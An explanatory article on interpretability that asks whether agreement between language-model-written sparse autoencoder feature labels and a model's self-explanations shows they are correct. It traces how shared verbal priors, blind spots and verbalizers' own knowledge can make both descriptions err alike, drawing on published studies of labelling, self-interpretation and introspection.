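# Errors shared by language-model-written feature labels and a model's self-explanations

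## Features, labels and self-explanations: what is being compared

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. This is hard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they compute with long lists of numbers whose meanings no engineer chose. Many researchers now split these lists into simpler parts, called features, and have a second language model write a short description, or label, for each. Some also have the model under study describe the same features itself, which produces self-explanations. When the two descriptions of a feature match, researchers often count this as evidence that both are right. But the descriptions can also match because both language models made the same mistake.

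### Activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, an activation has 4,096 numbers. The target model is the model whose activations researchers want to describe.

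Most numbers in the list don't track one recognisable thing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, cite earlier researchers who found that most single neurons respond in contexts with little in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model has more features than dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them.

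A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to pull the overlapping features apart. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write as

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds an offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and applies a simple function $f$. The result $\mathbf{z}$ is a much longer list of $m$ numbers, nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies $\mathbf{z}$ by a second matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds an offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to produce $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, an approximate copy of $\mathbf{h}$. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the copy close, under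 a constraint that lets only a small subset of features contribute to each reconstruction (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). The target model stays frozen during this training.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with about 131,000 features at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, or 32 for every number in the activation. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features were non-zero at any one time.

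Writing the decoder as a sum makes it plain what a feature is:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Feature $i$ is the pair of $z_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$. The number $z_i$ is its strength, which changes from token to token. The column $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction in the space of activations, which stays the same. That is all the training delivers. The objective rewards a close copy made from few parts, and words and concepts play no role in it. If feature 20,417 happens to track something a person would recognise, somebody still has to find out what and write it down.

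### Two ways to name a feature

Suppose that feature 20,417 in an imaginary target model tracks lateness of any kind. It activates most strongly on the word "overdue" in sentences about unpaid invoices and rent, and more weakly on late trains, babies past their due date and apologies that should have come years ago. We can specify this behaviour because the feature is invented, but a researcher studying a real feature would not know it in advance.

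The established method names a feature from the text that activates it. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and described the results as imperfect. Other researchers soon applied the method to SAE features. They run the target model over a large body of text, pick out the passages that activate a feature most strongly (its top-activating examples), and give these to a second language model, the labeller, which writes a short description called the label. For feature 20,417, the labeller receives a page of invoices and rent arrears and writes "references to overdue payments". It receives only the passages, not the direction $\mathbf{w}_i$. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts labels of this sort for many SAEs, and much of the research relies on them.

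The newer method uses the feature's direction instead of the passages. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked the target model for the meaning of the word "X", replaced its internal activation at "X" with a scaled copy of the feature's direction, and let it complete the answer. That answer is the self-explanation, which for feature 20,417 might be "a bill that someone has failed to pay on time". This method is appealing because the model that produced a representation may also be well placed to interpret it, as Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. The term "self-explanation" is sometimes used loosely. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tune a copy of the target to give the descriptions, and they acknowledge that the fine-tuned copy is no longer strictly the same model.

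A label and a self-explanation can differ without either being wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe a feature in Google's small model Gemma 2B that fires most strongly on the word "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. The Neuronpedia label identified the word, while the self-explanation conveyed its broader meaning. Comparing the two therefore requires deciding whether differently worded texts amount to the same description. With thousands of features, another language model, called the judge, usually makes that decision.

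### Agreement in place of an answer key

Feature labels are compared with a model's self-explanations because there is no independent record of what a feature represents. A person can check a photo classifier's answer by looking at the photo, but has no equally direct way to check a label for feature 20,417. Labels can be partly checked, for instance by testing whether they predict which new passages will activate the feature, but according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), their reliability "remains an open concern". A second description from a different source therefore seems the natural thing to ask for.

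Researchers have used such comparisons in several ways. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggested in July 2024 that one could start with self-interpreted features, look for disagreements with the labelling pipeline, and use slower automated agents to find the true explanation. This scheme would not re-examine features on which the two explanations agree. Li and colleagues rely more heavily on agreement. They treat Neuronpedia labels as "ground-truth" and have a judge grade new descriptions by their similarity to those labels. Meng and colleagues report a similar figure, Reference Agreement, which is the proportion of features for which a judge finds that the new description agrees with the Neuronpedia one. But they caution that this figure does not establish that a description is correct, because the reference labels are themselves inferred from example passages.

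Most of this comparison rests on a claim by Kharlapenko and colleagues that self-explanation "has different errors to auto-interp" (automatic labelling). Across half of the features in one layer of Gemma 2B, with the weakest cases removed, a judge found that the label and the self-explanation agreed about 51% of the time. The researchers then checked by hand 100 features on which the two disagreed. Exactly one of the two texts was right for 42 of these features on a lenient reading, and for 41 on a strict one. So the two methods do often fail separately, at least when the labels are weak (GPT-3.5 wrote these from only a few passages each). But the researchers did not check the features on which the texts agreed, which would include any where both texts made the same mistake.

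Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They had no answer key for traits such as assertiveness either, so they were reassured when two tests of the same trait gave similar results. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explain when such agreement supports a measurement. They describe convergent validity as "a confirmation by independent measurement procedures", which requires methods with different sources of error to give the same result. They call agreement between two very similar methods reliability, which is weaker support because both methods can make the same error.

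Campbell and Fiske reason that every score mixes the trait with features of the method used to measure it. If two methods share something besides the trait, their scores will correlate partly for that reason. In one of their data sets, 124 first-year students of clinical psychology were rated on 22 traits by themselves, by three teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by the assessment staff. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. Campbell and Fiske offer several reasons why staff and teammates agreed best overall. Both looked at the student from outside, and both scores drew on three people. The staff had also seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Campbell and Fiske presume that this had little influence, since the staff had so much other evidence, but we can't tell from the 0.71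 correlation alone. They emphasize the comparison between self-ratings and teammate ratings, where the methods were entirely separate.

They also treat independence as a matter of degree. Where complete independence is out of reach, their advice is to vary the sources of data and the processes of classification as much as possible. (The framework is still in use: Marsh et al. published an extension of it in 2026.)

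By that standard, the label and the self-explanation are reasonably separate in their data, since one starts from passages and the other from a direction, so their agreement carries some information. They are much less separate in classification, because in both cases a language model turns the evidence into English, and the two models have usually learned from similar text. Sometimes the separation is weaker still. Li, Meng and Pepper and their colleagues all trained their describing systems on existing labels, which makes those systems somewhat like staff who had read the teammates' sheets. It is therefore unclear how much of the agreement between the two texts is about the feature.

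### What the two texts could share

The label and self-explanation for feature 20,417 both describe unpaid bills, but the feature tracks lateness in general. A judge would still count the two texts as a match, so their agreement shows less than it seems to. This is a shared error, a mistake that appears in both texts because of something they have in common other than the feature. That common factor could be one of several things.

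One source of shared error is the verbal prior, meaning the probabilities a language model assigns to different descriptions before it has any evidence about a feature. For example, "words related to finance" is more probable than "the second name in a list of three". Pepper and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small adapter to help a frozen model describe its own features. The adapter turns each direction $h$ into $\alpha h + b$, where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector that stays the same for every feature. Learning $\alpha$ alone reduced the model's loss on the label text only from 4.83 to 4.54. Adding $b$ reduced it to 1.79 and accounted for about 85% of the gain that their best adapter achieved. They describe $b$ as acting like "an interpretation prior". Since $b$ is constant, it cannot carry information about any particular feature, so much of what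 the adapter learned must have been how labels in general tend to be worded. The 85% doesn't measure how much of each description is generic, however, because $b$ may also put the model in a state where it makes better use of $h$. If the labeller and target have similar verbal priors, weak evidence will lead both to the same stock phrase, though stronger evidence should make this less likely.

With blind spots, the problem is instead what both texts leave out. EleutherAI describes a feature that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with no evident pattern, but made words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The labeller identified this effect only after the researchers gave it a list of the words the feature promotes. Suppose that feature 20,417 likewise makes the target model more likely to write an apology in the next sentence. Passages chosen for high strength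 wouldn't show this. The direction might contain this information, but a prompt that asks for the meaning of a word tends to elicit a definition rather than a description of effects. If neither text mentions apologies, the judge has no disagreement to mark, and more passages of the same sort won't help.

The two models can also share factual mistakes. Suppose the feature also fires on "demurrage", the charge for keeping a chartered ship in port beyond the agreed time, and both models have wrongly learned from the same web pages that demurrage is a customs duty. The label and the self-explanation will then both mention taxes. More evidence about the feature would not correct the mistake, because the labeller would misread each new shipping contract in the same way. A describer with a different background, such as a person who has worked in shipping, would catch it.

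## How a language model writes a label from top-activating examples

The labeller receives passages but not the feature's direction, so its label depends on which passages researchers select and on which descriptions it tends to write anyway. Either influence can produce a label that fits every passage in the prompt but misdescribes the feature.

### From a body of text to a phrase

To label feature 20,417, the imaginary feature that tracks lateness, researchers first run the target model over a large body of text and record the feature's strength on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, split into stretches of 256 tokens. Even this much text doesn't activate every feature. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features at each layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

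In the basic version of the method, the researchers then rank the passages by the feature's highest strength in each and keep the top few. They trim each passage to a short excerpt and mark the tokens on which the feature fired. Paulo and colleagues use excerpts of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the firing tokens and list the strengths underneath. In one of their sample passages, the brackets enclose "over the moon", and the feature has a strength of 9 on "moon" and lower strengths on "over" and "the".

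The marked passages go into a prompt with instructions. Under the instructions that Paulo and colleagues published, the labeller must briefly describe what the examples have in common, must not list several possible interpretations, and need not mention uninformative examples. These rules keep the labels readable, but when the passages support two descriptions equally well, the labeller has to return only one, and a reader can't tell that there was another candidate.

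This procedure began with OpenAI's work on GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that the researchers ran 50,000 texts through the model and wrote each neuron's explanation from the 20 that activated it most strongly, because these led to better explanations than random texts did. GPT-4 received each text as a column of tokens with the activation strength beside each one. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the correlation between the predicted and real activations was the explanation's simulator score. OpenAI reported that most of the explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

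Paulo and colleagues made the method cheap enough to use on SAEs. They estimated that labelling a million features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, would cost $200. They also changed which passages the labeller receives. By default, it gets 40 from across the feature's range of activation strengths.

Neuronpedia offers several labelling methods, and the ones it designed also start from the top passages. For more capable labellers, it recommends a method that supplies the token where the feature peaks in each passage, 24 tokens of text around that peak, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. Researchers find the promoted tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the target model uses to score possible next tokens. A simpler Neuronpedia method leaves out the promoted tokens. In May 2025, Neuronpedia added promoted tokens to its copy of OpenAI's method and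 asked the labeller to be more concise and to omit openings such as "phrases related to".

The labeling method can change the label a good deal. In Neuronpedia's listing for one feature in Gemma 2 2B, the label from OpenAI's original method describes a subject ("statements discussing the limitations and explanations of scientific models and mechanisms"), while a label from the newer method describes a position in a sentence ("followed by 'explain'"). Different language models wrote the two labels, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

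### What the passages leave out

The top-activating passages leave out a feature's weaker activations. If a feature fires at full strength on unpaid bills and at a third of that on late trains, the prompt will include no passages about late trains, however many the text contains. The label will then tend to be too narrow.

The prompt usually also lacks near misses, which are passages that closely resemble the top examples but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A labeller that receives only passages where the feature fires can't rule out the simpler description, "the word 'stop'". Adding random passages where the feature doesn't fire does little to help. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, according to Paulo and colleagues, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word. Without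 near misses, labels tend to be too broad, a fault that *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports in existing SAE labels. A label can also be too narrow and too broad at once. "Overdue payments" omits the late trains, and it would also be too broad if feature 20,417 didn't fire on overdue tax.

Passages also show little about how the feature affects the model's output, as with the feature that made "she" and "her" more likely. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, but the prompt would contain the same passages in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

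Promoted tokens should fill some of this last gap. But when EleutherAI gave its labeller extra information of this kind, the label scores did not improve significantly, and the information often led the labeller to write vaguer descriptions. However, those scores only measure how well a label predicts where a feature fires, so correctly describing the feature's effects would do little to raise them.

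### How the verbal prior enters

One label on Neuronpedia includes the labeller's written reasoning. The ten passages contained titles such as *The Importance of Being Earnest* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and the feature activated most strongly on words like "Importance" and "Kill". The labeller drafted more than a dozen descriptions, including "famous book and movie titles", "title fragments and their continuation" and "first word of titles". The last is wrong because none of the ten peak words comes first in its title. Many of the others fit. The promoted tokens included "of", "quiero" and "Sincerely", and the labeller set most of them aside because they had no obvious connection to English titles. Its final label was "famous titles and their continuation". A model's written reasoning may not record how it arrived at an answer, but these drafts show that many descriptions can fit the same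 ten passages.

When several descriptions fit, something other than the passages has to decide between them. Bayes' rule offers a simple account of how this could work:

$$p(D \mid E) \propto p(E \mid D)\,p(D).$$

Here $E$ is the set of examples and $D$ is a description. The term $p(E \mid D)$ is the likelihood, or how probable these examples would be if the description were correct. The term $p(D)$ is the labeller's verbal prior for that description. To compare two descriptions, we divide one by the other:

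$$\frac{p(D_1 \mid E)}{p(D_2 \mid E)} = \frac{p(E \mid D_1)}{p(E \mid D_2)} \times \frac{p(D_1)}{p(D_2)}.$$

Suppose a labeller gives the description "overdue payments" a prior probability of 0.10 and "lateness of any kind" a prior of 0.01, and the five top passages are equally probable under both. The passages then leave the prior odds unchanged, at 10 to 1 in favour of "overdue payments". A labeller that chose between the two in proportion to these odds would write "overdue payments" in about ten runs out of eleven, and one that always returned the more probable phrase would write it every time. If the feature in fact responds to lateness of any kind, running the labeller again would usually repeat the mistake and so seem to confirm it, as would using a second labeller with a similar prior.

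Now suppose the prompt also contains five passages about late trains and babies past their due date, on which the feature fires more weakly, and that each is three times as probable under "lateness of any kind" as under "overdue payments". This is a cautious figure, since a feature for overdue payments should hardly respond to a late train at all. Together the five passages favour lateness by a factor of $3^5 = 243$. The prior favours overdue payments by 10 to 1, so the final odds are about 24 to 1 for lateness, the correct description. At least three such passages are needed to outweigh the prior, but top-only selection often leaves out all of them because the feature fires more weakly on them.

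The assumption that the top passages fit both descriptions equally well holds only if the labeller allows for researchers having picked the strongest cases, and prompts don't always mention this. If the labeller treats the passages as a random sample, the absence of other kinds of lateness, such as late trains, counts as evidence against a general lateness feature. Suppose half of the lateness in ordinary text concerns money. Five passages about unpaid bills would then have a probability of 1 in 32 under "lateness of any kind", and the odds in favour of "overdue payments" would rise from 10:1 to 320:1.

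This is a model of the process, and its numbers are invented. Nobody appears to have measured a labeller's prior over feature descriptions and then checked whether its labels follow the rule. Labellers do seem to have habits of wording. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, prints a random sample of 25 labels for features in Gemma 2 2B. Eight of them open with "references to" and four with "terms related to". But an accurate label can open with a stock phrase, so these habits don't show that the prior has led to errors.

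Agreement between labellers is just as hard to interpret. Neuronpedia's page for one feature lists labels from GPT-4o mini and two Claude models, and all three describe phrases that provide explanations. The models may agree because they have similar priors or because the feature is easy to describe. Campbell and Fiske would call this agreement reliability, since the models all used the same method.

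The target model does not read the selected passages when it describes a feature from its direction, so a bad selection should not affect its description. The prior is therefore more likely than the selection to cause an error that the label and the self-explanation share.

### Patterns that change with the passages

Top examples caused problems even before researchers had language models write the labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They found different patterns for the same neuron, number 221, depending on which collection of text they used. With questions from the website Quora, the neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a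 date. With novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Two people read sets of ten sentences drawn from four collections. They did not know whether a set contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron, those for a random direction in the space of activations, or sentences picked at random. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, even though there is no particular reason to expect the model to use those directions. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

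Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ones that lie furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences comes out on top in each. (They list annotator error as a further possible source.)

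The BERT study looked at an old model and at activations for whole sentences, so its findings don't transfer directly to SAE features. Paulo and colleagues tested SAE labels with fuzzing, in which a language model reads a label and judges whether the feature fires on the marked tokens in a passage. Labels for a trained SAE had a median score of 0.76. Labels for an SAE with random, untrained weights scored 0.55, barely above the 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. Trained features therefore support more useful labels than random directions do. Still, as in the BERT study, a clear pattern in the top ten passages is weak evidence that the feature tracks that pattern. The readers in that study were people, so the mistake of trusting such a pattern doesn't depend on a language model writing the label.

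Paulo and colleagues also measured what top-only selection costs. They labelled over 500 features from top passages alone and from passages across the whole range, then tested the labels on 100 firing passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 silent ones. The results depended on the test:

| Passages given to the labeller | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
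| Random firing examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Examples from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

In detection, a language model judges whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. The embedding test uses a small model to measure how close in meaning the passage is to the label, and the top-only labels did best on this test. The median differences between labels are small, but the medians combine passages that activate the feature strongly and weakly. All the labels were less accurate on passages with weaker activations, and the top-only labels declined fastest. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on top passages alone would not have revealed this. Such a test would omit the weaker passages, just as the examples used to write the top-only labels did.

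For some features, using only the top passages lowered the score much more. One feature fired most strongly on the word "buffer", and the top-only label described a buffer as something that separates or protects one thing from another. The wider selection also contained "buff" and the television character Buffy. A label that covered these scored 0.95 on fuzzing, against 0.80 for the top-only label, which suggests that the feature responds partly to a string of letters. The top passages contained no evidence against the top-only label. Wider selection can also produce a worse label. For a feature about food, the varied passages led to a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.57, while the label from top passages mentioned eating and leftovers and scored 0.89.

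On 100 features, labels written by a person scored about the same on fuzzing and detection as labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If language models' habits of description were the main problem, the person's labels should have scored higher, so much of the error may come from the passages used to write the labels. But the comparison can't rule out a preference for familiar descriptions as the cause, since people have that preference too.

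It is also debatable whether a label should cover weak activations at all. EleutherAI suggests that they tend to be less related to the "true" feature. Grindrod's possible explanation is that features overlap in the model's activations, so one feature can weakly activate others that have nothing to do with the text. If so, a label that ignores weak activations may be ignoring noise. However, Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that a neuron's highest range of activation accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest. Neurons usually mix more concepts than SAE features do, so the highest range could account for a larger share of a feature's effect.

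Grindrod describes a real feature whose label seems to miss its pattern. The feature comes from an SAE that Anthropic researchers trained on a very small, single-layer model. According to its machine-written label, it fires on words for "physical actions and states involving force or effort". Grindrod noticed that it also fired, at about 8% of its maximum strength, on "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes himself growing grim about the mouth, which involves no force or effort. In the top passages, he found phrases such as "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", and concluded that the feature appears to fire on verbs that take a body part as one of their arguments. This description fits both the top passages and the weak activation on "growing".

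"Physical actions" is a more familiar kind of description than a rule about the arguments of verbs, so we would expect this error from the verbal prior. This is only one feature, though, and Grindrod did not test his description on new text. Selecting only top-activating passages can't fully explain the error, because this labeller also received passages that activated the feature less strongly and a list of the tokens that the feature promotes.

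## How a model describes its own features, and what it adds from its own knowledge

A target model that describes feature 20,417 from its direction avoids the problem of badly chosen passages. But it still has to turn a list of numbers into an English sentence, and in doing so it can add information that the direction doesn't contain.

### Replacing a word with a vector

The simplest methods need no extra training, because language models can already answer questions about the text in a prompt. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a prompt with a placeholder, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message". The model processes the prompt up to an early layer, where the researchers overwrite the activation at the placeholder with the one they want to describe. The later layers then process that activation as if it came from a real message, and the model writes out what that message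 would be.

Chen and colleagues had the target model read an account of events in a text-based game. They then inserted the activation from the last mention of an object into the model and had it choose between two descriptions of the object's state. They report that the answers recovered 60% to 80% of the information about these states, about as much as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples. The inserted activation therefore clearly influences the answer.

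Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, give a general form for methods of this kind:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{X} \leftarrow f(\mathbf{h}).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation to describe, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{X}$ is the activation at the placeholder in the new prompt, and $f$ is a mapping between them. SelfIE copies the activation unchanged. With a suitable $f$, a different, more capable model can write the description. Any language model that puts a vector into words in this way is a verbalizer, whether or not it is a copy of the target.

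Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed the name "Alexander the Great" through a model's layers. The descriptions of its final token mentioned first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. The researchers interpret this as the model gradually working out whom the name refers to. But the early activations may hold little more than the word "Great", in which case the verbalizer could be supplying a famous phrase to go with it. The researchers acknowledge that computation after the replacement can add information, so the original activation may not have held everything in the description.

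Kharlapenko and colleagues used the same method when they asked Gemma 2B about the word "X". They inserted $\alpha\mathbf{w}_i$, the feature's direction multiplied by a scale $\alpha$, at layer 2, and began the model's answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is". When a model processes ordinary text, the feature's strength $z_i$ determines how much of the direction enters the activation. Here no text determines that amount, so the researchers have to choose $\alpha$.

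### How the scale changes the answer

Kharlapenko and colleagues often got contradictory explanations of the same feature when the scale was too low. When it was too high, the explanations became generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific".

Bayes' rule may help explain the low scales. If the vector is too weak to favour one description over another, the description depends on the model's verbal prior, and each run can produce a different guess. The high scales are harder to explain, but a very large vector may be so unlike ordinary activations that the later layers can't use it. In both cases, the text becomes more like what the model would write about an unknown word. A researcher can notice contradictory answers by running the model several times, but a generic answer is harder to catch because it is true of almost any feature.

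The researchers looked for a way to choose the scale automatically. One of their measures is the entropy of the answer's first word, which is low when the model strongly favours one word. Entropy often dipped at scales between 30 and 50, and the best explanation was frequently found at this dip. But the lowest entropy usually came at smaller scales, and sometimes at zero, where the placeholder contained nothing of the feature, so a model can be most certain of its first word when it has no feature to describe.

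The other main measure, self-similarity, compares the feature's direction with the model's activation at the end of the prompt. It kept rising after the explanations had turned generic, so the direction was still present in the model when the explanations no longer conveyed its meaning. Combining the two measures picked out good scales more often than using either alone.

Even at a good scale, the wording of the question can produce the wrong kind of answer. Feature 14,054 in Gemma 2B fires only on words that start with "Char". When asked for a meaning, the model gave answers such as "a give or gift", apparently a definition of "charity", and another that seems to define "charming". Both words start with those letters, but a reader could hardly tell from the answers that the feature responds to spelling.

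A label can contain the same mistake for a different reason. The top-only label for the "buffer" feature described what a buffer does, although the feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy". If researchers asked a model what that feature's direction means, the model might well define a buffer too. Both explanations would then give the same meaning and omit the spelling.

Kharlapenko and colleagues partly solved this problem by prompting the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written, which recovers some of the tokens that activate a feature. When the prompt fails, the model usually produces a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the instruction.

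A reader who experimented with their method found other ways the prompt affected the answers. Replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" changed the explanations at high scales, and some explanations described "X" as a letter of the alphabet. The reader got better results by adding five to ten of the feature's top passages to the prompt, with the vector in place of the word that fired. The model then named "compile" correctly at every scale tried from 10 to 100. But one explanation of the "Char" feature mentioned a prison ministry, which came from a passage. Adding passages also makes the self-explanation much less independent of the label, because the labeller reads the same passages.

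Belinda Li and colleagues used these untrained self-explanations as a baseline for their fine-tuned describers. They tried five scales for each feature in Llama-3.1-8B and kept the best result, so the scores are an upper bound. For comparison, they also gave each feature the Neuronpedia label of the most similar feature in their training data.

| Description | Similarity to the Neuronpedia label | Simulator score |
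|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-explanation, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Label borrowed from the most similar feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| The feature's own Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 |

All scores are out of 100, and a judge rated the similarity. The borrowed labels resembled the correct labels much more closely than the self-explanations did, but predicted the features' activations slightly less well. One likely reason for their higher similarity is that they came from the same labelling process as the correct labels, and so shared their style and level of detail. Similarity ratings can evidently depend on something other than how accurately a label describes the feature.

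### Whose knowledge the description contains

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything about a target model beyond the text it has just read. They compared Patchscopes with a verbalizer fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies, athletes' sports and the companies behind products. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations.

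On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the trained verbalizer both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the trained verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes did badly even though the researchers inserted each activation at every layer in turn and accepted a correct answer from any layer. The trained verbalizer did better than the baseline on some tasks, such as identifying athletes' sports on Llama, where it scored 84% and the baseline 76%. But a model can pass this test without the activations, so the test can't show that a verbalizer got its answers from the activations.

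The researchers then asked whether the activations contain enough of the original text to explain the verbalizers' success. They trained an inversion model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. A second model then answered the question, given only the question and the reconstruction. With activations for every token, the two models together were right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained verbalizer. With the activation for only one token, they matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore answer many of these questions by recovering the input text and then using its own knowledge.

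To separate the two models' knowledge, Millicent Li and colleagues made up people with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews about these people, so that it learned facts the verbalizer had never met. They prepared three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the person's name in a stereotyped way. In the second they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third the names and the attributes were both fantasy. They also ran two further tests in which the verbalizer learned the fantasy facts itself. Averaged over the six attributes, the results for Llama were:

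| What the target learned | What the verbalizer learned | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped facts | None of these facts | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled facts | None of these facts | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy facts | None of these facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy facts | Fantasy facts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| None of these facts | Fantasy facts | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The target had learned the shuffled facts as well as the stereotyped ones, but the verbalizers could report the shuffled facts far less often. Given activations from the target with shuffled facts, the trained verbalizer gave answers that fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so it seems to have recovered the person's name and guessed the rest.

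The bottom row is the clearest sign that verbalizers use their own knowledge. The target had learned nothing about the fantasy people, so an accurate description of its activations could not have contained their attributes. The verbalizers supplied these attributes anyway, about as often as they did when the target had learned them. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because the fantasy world used in the last two rows had at most ten possible values for each attribute, but the values must still have come from the verbalizer.

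These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions. They also used activations from particular texts, whereas a feature's direction comes from training an SAE on a huge number of activations, so there is no single input text to reconstruct from it. The direction could still identify a word, as the "compile" direction does, and the model could then describe that word from general knowledge.

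When the target model describes its own features, additions are harder to notice than when a different model describes them, because everything the target adds is something it knows, even if the feature has nothing to do with it. The shared mistake about demurrage could arise this way. The direction would only have to identify the word, and the model would add the customs duty from its own knowledge.

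### Asking a model in words

Researchers can also question a model about itself without inserting a vector. This is of little use for naming SAE features, because the SAE is a separate network and the model has no access to its numbering, so any answer about "feature 20,417" would be made up. But researchers have asked models about their own behaviour and knowledge to test whether they have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

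The evidence that models draw on knowledge of themselves is mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict it from the same record of behaviour. Each model predicted itself more accurately than the others predicted it. The researchers also trained the models in each pair to predict each other, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

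In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, then compared each model's answers with the probabilities it assigned to text. If models could introspect, their answers should match their own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. The study found no evidence of this. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on null results. Training may also matter, since Binder's models were trained to predict their own behaviour and Song's were not.

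A correct self-report doesn't by itself show privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the report depended on surface cues in the text, which anyone could have used.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations. On some trials he added a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry", and he asked the models whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought on trials without an injection. Lindsey cautions that the model may have made up the rest of its answer, including remarks about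 how the thought felt.

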